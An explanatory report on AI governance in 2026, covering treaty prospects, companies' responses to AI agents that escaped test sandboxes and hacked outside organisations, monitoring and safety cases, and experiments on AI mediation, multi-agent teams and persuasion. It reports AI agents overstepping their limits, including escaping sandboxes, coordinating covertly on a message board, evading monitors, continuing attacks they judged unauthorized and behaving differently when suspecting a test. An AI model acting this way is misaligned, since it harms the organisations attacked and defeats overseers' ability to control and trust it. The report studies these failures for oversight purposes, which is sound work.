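Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued in 2026 that rapid progress on governing AI worldwide may be possible only after the consequences of inaction become too severe to accept. According to Chatham House, America has little reason to sign an international agreement, because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods. Plan A's auditors would need much of that access, though verification methods that protect secrets might reduce the problem. Regulators also have far less money than the industry. The European Union set aside €1 billion to carry out its AI law, while analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest $527 billion in 2026.

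Chatham House cites the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis as cases where experts had long understood the risks but governments acted only after the failure. Chernobyl is a good parallel to the AI incident channel. After the accident in April 1986, Soviet officials said nothing in public until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, countries had adopted a convention requiring them to warn one another about nuclear accidents.

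The five historical cases support the claim only in part. Biologists paused their work before any accident, and Nixon gave up biological weapons without a crisis. The ozone treaty followed the alarming discovery of a hole over Antarctica, but it came before any wave of skin cancer. Crises don't always help, either. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, America and the Soviet Union moved towards arms control, but the Soviet Union also built many more missiles. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but there is still no treaty on gain-of-function research. AI Impacts adds that Chernobyl was a strong argument for safer reactors, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

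Chatham House is more persuasive when it says that people should prepare for a crisis before it happens. Governments signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. This gave them a framework to build on, and they agreed on limits within about two and a half years. The incident channel and the AI dialogue could serve the same purpose, even though they restrict nothing yet. Chatham House had expected limited cooperation of this kind, so the autumn's agreements don't count against its argument.

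### What would settle the dispute

Restraint lasted longest when others could see cheating, when someone controlled something cheaters needed, and when countries had a substitute or doubted that the technology was worth much. AI partly has the first two advantages. As long as training a leading model depends on large data centres, that training is more like enriching uranium than growing germs. AI largely lacks the third advantage. Maas notes that countries found it easier to abandon projects that took a long time and earned nothing along the way, whereas AI companies can sell each new model. He also finds that restraint was easier when the public disliked a technology or a single institution was in charge of it, and that both are less true of AI.

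Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, goes further and argues that AI compares badly with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on every feature that helped countries control them. One disadvantage he lists is that compliance with limits on AI can't be verified. But countries could hardly verify the biological weapons ban, and the Oxford report on AI treaties was fairly hopeful about checking data centres. His main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from almost no drones to thousands a month within two years, but two countries at war are a poor guide to what rivals will do in peacetime. He is right that AI serves both the economy and the military, which makes it harder to give up than biological weapons.

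Limits on AI may also have to meet a higher standard than limits on nuclear weapons. Nine nuclear powers is a good result compared with what Kennedy feared, because each additional country adds to the danger without making disaster certain. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, as AI Impacts thinks possible, a ban that nine countries ignored would have failed.

Pessimists and optimists can both explain a hotline, because neither country has to give anything up to set one up. A pause of about two weeks, like those OpenAI made in 2026, is also weak evidence for either side, since America believes it is a year or more ahead. The clearest evidence for the optimists would be America accepting a written limit on its own training while it still thinks it is winning, and both countries letting inspectors in and keeping the agreement after one catches the other breaking it. The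 pessimists would have a much stronger case if both governments publicly accepted the danger and had a reliable way to check each other, but still refused to sign. A smaller test will come in December, when the two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. They could put the promise about military AI in writing there and define what counts as a major military operation.

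## Do institutions react to AI dangers in time?

Any limit on AI, whether set by a company or a treaty, depends on somebody noticing a danger early enough to act. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their AI models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI called its case a "warning shot", meaning a visible incident that reveals a danger before an irreversible disaster. The companies published enough dates to work out how long they and the authorities took to respond.

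### How the models got out

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack so they know which safeguards it needs. They put it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), switch off some of its usual safeguards and give it a practice target.

OpenAI's agents, AI systems that work through long tasks on their own, were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they gained both through an internal server that supplied them with software. On 12 May one agent left a note on the server asking others for a missing file, and agents came to use the server as a message board. They also found that they could make it visit websites for them, and told one another how. In July many of them were stuck on hacking puzzles that no OpenAI model had solved. They looked for answers at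 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. One agent reasoned that this was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had told Claude there was no internet access, but a mistake in a contractor's test environment had left the connection open, so the models did not have to escape. In the most worrying case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to the public library from which programmers install Python software. The program stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real computers ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used passwords stolen from that computer to get further into the company's systems.

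Meta confirmed a similar break-in in August, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

### From event to response

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test, and Anthropic does not notice |
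| April | The earliest of three more Claude break-ins |
| 12 May | OpenAI's agents begin leaving messages for one another |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees some of the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI rebuilds the overloaded server, which wipes the message board, and resumes testing. The agents build a new board |
| 10–12 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
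| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the intrusion publicly |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and it admits responsibility |
| 23–30 July | Anthropic halts its hacking tests, searches its records and discloses three break-ins |
| 2 August | The European Commission gains powers to inspect and fine AI developers |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
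| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January break-in |
| 20 September–1 October | Another OpenAI model gets online, and the company pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| By mid-October | The European Commission has reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Mid-November | California sues OpenAI, which agrees to let in four outside assessors and publishes new containment rules |
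| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal investigations of both companies |

The delays follow from these dates:

| Response | Counted from | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detects the agents' activity as a threat | Their first message | 68 |
| OpenAI tells the public | Its security alert | 2 |
| Anthropic halts its own hacking tests | OpenAI's disclosure | 2 |
| Anthropic discloses three break-ins | OpenAI's disclosure | 9 |
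| Anthropic finds the January break-in | The break-in | More than 180 |
| The Commission questions both companies | OpenAI's disclosure | At most about 86 |
| California sues OpenAI | OpenAI's disclosure | About 120 |
| The Commission's plan to investigate becomes known | OpenAI's disclosure | 136 |

The companies were slow to notice the incidents but acted quickly once they did. OpenAI was slow partly because the people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that colleagues had glimpsed in May. Hugging Face reported the intrusion three days before OpenAI's own alert. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had gone public, and the first two victims it reached had noticed nothing. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed the January case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

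Regulators had to wait for the companies to tell them, which is a reason not to blame them for the first two months, but it also means their speed depends on companies being honest. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that while OpenAI dealt with Hugging Face, it kept quiet about another incident, in which a model turned a wiki page into a message board for agents. The company has since begun work on rules for disclosing such cases.

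### OpenAI's new rules and the second escape

OpenAI stopped some of its research systems immediately after the July break-in. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also moved risky work into stronger sandboxes and set up automated monitors to check agents' actions and, where possible, their reasoning. The monitors added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work they watched. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work.

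About a month later the rules failed. On 20 September OpenAI asked an agent to find obscure information without using the live internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models After Agent Bypasses Internet* reports that the agent struggled, began probing its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It asked the chatbot a simple question about France, then sent 18 more requests for help with its task. The automatic stop didn't work, so staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. That was five times as long as the August rule allowed for the most serious alerts. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the agent had exploited a misconfiguration in the system that looks up web addresses.

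OpenAI already had a safety case for this work, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Writing assumptions down has some value even when they fail, because engineers then know which one to fix. OpenAI paused the rest of its most advanced training, testing and tool use for the 11 days it took to fix this one. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. The paper describes arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants as a goal.

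In November OpenAI said that it now trained frontier models without live internet access. It had also built *Control Room*, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and automatically if the system breaks. Control Room addresses the failed switch, but the 35 seconds begin only after a monitor or a person triggers a stop. In the summer, most of the 68 days passed before anyone at OpenAI realized that a stop was needed.

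### Seven months is a long time in AI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that, of the research tasks the company gave its agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% unaided in March and 46% in October. About 206 days passed between the first message on the server in May and the report of the planned European investigations in December, roughly as long as the agents took to double their success rate.

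The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, so research as a whole did not double in speed. It still gives a sense of the difficulty a regulator faces. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 17 November OpenAI had released the considerably stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, gives the regulator no extra time when the harm comes from a test.

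Companies can also fall behind their own technology. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that by the spring it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Some of the tasks rewarded cheating, and Anthropic suspects that this contributed to the break-ins. In April, before it knew about any of the break-ins, it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them as faulty and put those back only after repairs. Anthropic therefore slowed down to let its checks catch up without public embarrassment pushing it to do so. It still missed some faults, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks.

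### Whether outsiders can judge the danger

Anthropic publicly reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. If limited capabilities are the main reason to think the risk is low, that reason weakens as models improve.

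METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who relied on public documents would therefore have been too optimistic. Outside review worked here, but it depended on Anthropic's agreement.

The evidence reviewers most need, a model's written reasoning, is becoming harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. In December the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what that reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes,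 recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older ones did. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about its own models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

The Mythos 5 case shows how visible reasoning can mislead. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran its new offline monitors on the record, they missed the incident because they took the model's reasoning as evidence that nothing real was at stake. Other defences did better, and a monitor that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's researchers also reran the model from points partway through the attack, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more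 willing to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Newer Claude models do better in a replica of that test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models about 30%. But the later models took such actions only after correctly stating that the replica was a simulation, so we can't tell from the test what they would do on the real internet. The UK institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone.

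OpenAI has invited outsiders to examine its work more closely, with mixed results. On 12 September Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In November the company signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, was to send six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but thought the terms fell short of the pledge. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the cuts affect its conclusions.

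By early December OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the starting terms, that the assessors could study the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and that they could ask for more. Neither has named a request that OpenAI refused, so it's hard to say who is right. Nightingale, a safety nonprofit, expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo has to negotiate access with the company it is inspecting, whereas an inspector under a treaty could at least point to a right of access.

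### What the public wants and what the law requires

In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast. A poll like this measures what people want, but provides little evidence of what they would give up for it or whether they would change their vote over it.

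The law does not do what that majority wants. The strongest rules are European. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August). The Commission can therefore punish carelessness, but these powers do not limit how capable a model may become. In October, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, also in The Next Web, described EU questions to both companies about how they contain and test their models. It added that some lawyers argue a research exemption covers the kind of testing that went wrong. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month.

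California has gone to court instead. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The federal government has relied more on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with companies under which OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

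OpenAI has also made promises of its own, and one of them shows why an outsider may need to interpret them. Under its safety policy, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if, for instance, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human help. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes the policy's promise to "halt further development" at that point until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August the company decided that its new model, Astra, might have reached that level. It paused much of the work on Astra, continued the rest under its strictest rules, and released a later version in November. This may well have kept the promise, because OpenAI did specify safeguards, as the policy requires. But the policy is voluntary, and OpenAI wrote it, rated the model and judged the safeguards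 itself. European law requires leading developers to adopt a policy of this kind, so the Commission could in principle do the checking.

### The record on the four abilities

Institutions were weakest at noticing dangers, and this ability has improved most. OpenAI took 68 days to notice the first danger but caught the September one the same day. Governments learned of the main cases from the companies. The exception is the UK AI Security Institute, which reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how badly its models might behave.

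Companies have gone further than governments in calling for agreement, at least in words. Anthropic wrote in August that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace AI together "as soon as possible". In the autumn Amodei proposed laws on the pace of frontier AI, and hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom points out that OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI suggested measuring them with a score for how well a model predicts text, but the score comes from its private software, which nobody outside the company can check. OpenAI also complained that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing without knowing whether other companies were being as careful. This is the case in the two-developer race that calls for assurance rather than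 fines.

So far, almost nobody except the companies has successfully enforced a rule. OpenAI enforced its own rules slowly in September and then built a faster switch. Anthropic now requires outside testers to commit to isolating its models and monitoring them throughout. By early December, the Commission could legally enforce a rule on both companies but had only asked questions.

The best evidence in institutions' favour is that they corrected themselves. In July Anthropic described its break-ins as closer to operational mistakes than to bad behaviour by Claude. In September it withdrew that judgement, said it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and called the behaviour misaligned. Anthropic had shares to sell, which gave it reasons to keep the kinder account. Still, each repair mostly dealt with the route the last model had used. OpenAI closed the software server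 in July, and the next model got out through the address system in September.

### Correction, or luck with harmless failures

An optimist can argue that the system worked in 2026. Companies disclosed embarrassing failures, one disclosure prompted searches at other companies within days, and two leading developers paused profitable work. The second escape at OpenAI did far less harm than the first. Astra is perhaps the best example, because OpenAI tightened its rules in response to early test results, before the model had hurt anyone. On this view, institutions learned something important within a few months and after only minor damage.

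A pessimist will answer that these failures were the easiest kind to learn from. The victims lost data and passwords. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they did, and OpenAI's investigators could read the agents' plans afterwards. A system capable of causing a disaster might leave no such record. Companies also resumed as soon as they had patched the hole. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying Axios interviews, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic find some unreleased models harder to control and have discussed keeping such models inside the company or stopping the training of stronger ones. Neither company has announced a general halt. Governments haven't reached a binding agreement either, although the summer's failures exposed the kind of gap between assumed and actual human control that Chatham House had listed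 as a possible trigger.

The pessimist is right that a good response to a recoverable accident is weak evidence of how institutions would handle an unrecoverable one, but institutions that handled even recoverable accidents badly would deserve less trust, as the optimist argues. On the evidence so far, companies can correct a fault once somebody has exposed it, but their ability to find a well-hidden one is almost untested.

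Whether institutions react in time could be tested without waiting for another accident. Anthropic has trained a model on faulty tasks to make it misbehave, and has watched it attack simulated companies. Outside assessors could place a model like that in a sealed copy of a company's research system, without telling the monitoring team when, and measure how long the team took to find it. Repeating this with each new generation would show whether detection is keeping up. If teams find the planted models quickly even when the models try to hide, the optimist's reading becomes much stronger. If detection takes longer as models improve, the 2026 record would look like luck.

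A simpler test for regulators is whether they act before anyone is harmed. If the Commission orders a company to change its testing or delays a model because an evaluation found a danger, that would be the first clear case of a government acting ahead of an AI disaster. If the Commission only issues a fine in 2027 for the events of July 2026, pessimists can reasonably say that it punished an old failure while companies moved on to newer models.

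## Does AI help or harm collective decisions?

Institutions have to govern AI while AI changes how they work. Critch and Forethought hope new tools will help groups decide well, while Kulveit and his co-authors fear AI will weaken people's influence over decisions. In experiments so far, AI has helped small groups find common ground and has persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters. In other experiments, teams of AI agents have wasted a budget that a single agent managed much better.

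### An AI mediator

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of the Habermas Machine, an AI system that looks for common ground among people who disagree. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who wrote about how people reach mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
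2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election with those rankings.
4. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner.
5. The system revises the statement, and the members vote again.

The tests ran in April and May 2023 with 5,734 people in the UK, according to Sharoff's *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The AI took seconds, while the human mediators took minutes. Members approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and the groups ended up less divided than before. DeepMind got similar results from a representative sample of the British public.

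A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and nobody in the experiment had to carry out what a statement said. Endorsing a fair summary is easier than accepting a tax or giving up a weapon. The system also depends on its designers' choices. Its first statements weighted majority and minority views by how many people held them, but the revised ones gave minority views more weight than that. A designer could change that balance by changing how the simulated election counts votes. Critch didn't want to leave that kind of power to future AI.

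*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also relays Volpe's objection that a machine built to produce consensus may miss the point of deliberation. Habermas himself did not think that discussion should aim at consensus. Sharoff describes another study in which people were less willing to take part in a discussion if AI ran it, especially if they already distrusted AI.

Faster decisions would still be valuable. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and officials spent 20 years arguing over who should get donated kidneys before they produced a formula that doctors and patients praised.

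### When everyone sends an AI

The Habermas Machine mainly saves the mediator's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them.

Experiments on AI agents that act for different people suggest that this could go badly. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios in which several people needed the same scarce resource, and usually ran each one 20 times. In some runs a single agent served everyone. In others each person had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The separate agents did worse in all four settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

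| What people shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A night's computing budget | 64% of the best possible result | 30% | A lead agent that ranked jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible result | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A fully booked clinic with urgent patients | 84% of cases handled properly | About 70% | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day |
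| A group meal or trip | Met one person's special request about twice as often | About half as often | Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages |

In the computing test, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that were active during the night fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Claude Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so an institution that judged its agents only by total output would have a reason to tolerate it.

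The group bookings show the difference between giving agents a rule and blocking an action. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents written rules against overriding one another, the Claude teams improved but still did it. When they blocked payment until the agents had read all messages, 73% of Claude Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with about 46% when they reran them unchanged. Putting a lead agent in charge of payment made almost no difference, although a lead had helped with the computing budget.

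The scenarios were artificial, and no human checked the Claude models' judgements of whether agents had asked permission. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that a lead or a common set of instructions won't always exist. That is a serious problem for the hope that AI negotiators could help rival countries, since America and China have no agreed lead and would each instruct their own AI.

AI agents can also fail when they all work for the same organisation. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of agents with one manager and eight programmers. One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the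 average cost at or below $1,000.

They couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents had to choose between spending more and missing sepsis cases, and the teams missed more cases than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the team's software caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other strong models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. But on a job that traded popular news articles against accurate ones, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A company therefore can't tell how safely a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

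Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in the teams finished their own parts but less often ran the whole program to see whether it missed patients. When they found missed patients, they were less likely to fix the fault. These differences accounted for 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis job but much less of the gap on the news job.

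Neither reviewing one another's work nor a group chat reliably helped the agents. The best remedy was for the manager to write down what the whole system had to do to be safe and share it with everyone, and for one agent to be responsible for safety, with the power to change anybody's code. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and gave them impossible goals. Still, people have the same weakness. For example, one OpenAI team glimpsed the agents' message board, and another never heard of it.

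Copies of the same AI may also make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that received the same record about a shared resource. When the agents ran on a model called Sol, giving each one a different number raised the average number of completed tasks from 6.0 to 7.25, probably because it gave identical agents a reason to act differently. Giving all nine the same number lowered the average to 5.1. If many officials ask one model for advice, they could similarly crowd into one choice.

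### How well AI changes minds

Voters and officials can also make bad decisions because someone has misled them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 paid participants. In most conversations, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

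| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | How much further AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

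The AI's advantage over the coached debaters came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims predicted how much opinion moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied.

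The AI also persuaded people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months.

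Other experiments have tested whether chatbots can sway voters. *AI chatbots can influence voters* (AFP, 2025) describes studies in which chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. About one in ten people in Canada and Poland said they would change their vote, as did about one in 25 in America. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, in which seven leading models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

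### Persuasion outside the experiment

In all these experiments, people agreed to have a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of those then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

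This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change the politics of people who use it for recipes and homework. But it covers only one economic policy, and people may bring up other subjects, such as their health or a local scandal, far more often. A company that controlled a popular chatbot could also shift opinion by a point among hundreds of millions of users, which would matter in a very close election. Even so, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument.

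Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in real politics and found none, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that it may be hard to turn AI's persuasive ability into real influence. Hackenburg and colleagues partly agree, because a 14-minute conversation is hard to arrange with someone who isn't paid to take part. But covert campaigns try not to leave evidence, so failing to find them is less reassuring than the result from Velez's experiment.

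The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points. An AI whose persuasive aim was disclosed beforehand reduced it by about 9 points, which was not detectably different from the ordinary version. Disclosure does seem to matter on ordinary political issues. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policies in which a chatbot persuaded people less after they learned that it was trying to persuade them. Requiring chatbots to declare their aims might therefore weaken political campaigns more than it weakens the debunking of conspiracy theories.

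### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots can mislead voters without trying to persuade them. In October 2026, a month before the American midterm elections, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% contained an error that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When asked how to vote in one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

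Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers. The test counted wrong answers but did not measure how many voters acted on them.

NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All of them refused at first, but when the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list, every chatbot except Gemini named candidates who matched the reporters' stated views. Campaigns have noticed how many people ask, and some now write material so that chatbots will repeat it.

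Chatbots do much better when they work from official information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced on 20 October that ChatGPT would use voting information that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. People who used a chatbot built on reliable sources said they were more likely to vote and felt more warmly towards the other party's supporters. These results are self-reported, and a trial that checked whether people voted would give stronger evidence. The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* project planned a randomised trial of a similar chatbot with voters in one Maryland county at the November 2026 midterms.

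### More papers than moderators can check

AI also makes it easy to send institutions more work than they can handle. The website arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, relies on volunteer moderators. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and that the latest batch produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. From 1 October the site limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris called this a stopgap while arXiv improved its tools and worked out new rules.

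Submissions had been growing by nearly 3% a month on average over those two years. A cap on each submitter doesn't limit how many people submit, so the total could keep rising even if everyone obeys it.

The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objected that arXiv was setting the pace of science by its volunteers' spare time. Rejected papers count towards the limit, and some scientists who work with AI can now get from a question to a result in days. She had a point, since the rule treats a careful researcher with three good papers like a careless one with three bad ones. But arXiv could introduce the limit at once, while better checking takes time to build. By her figures, submissions to the site's AI section had grown more than sixfold in two years. Researchers who want to warn about a dangerous AI often post their findings there, and readers now have far more papers to sort through.

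### Help and harm for the four abilities

AI currently seems to hinder people's ability to notice dangers at least as much as it helps. It can find facts quickly, but it produces more claims than people can check, and readers are bad at spotting the false ones. Teams of AI agents were less likely than a single agent to discover that their own software was unsafe. None of these experiments tested whether AI forecasts give governments earlier warning, the benefit Forethought most hopes for. An automated checker that kept up with automated writing would change this judgement.

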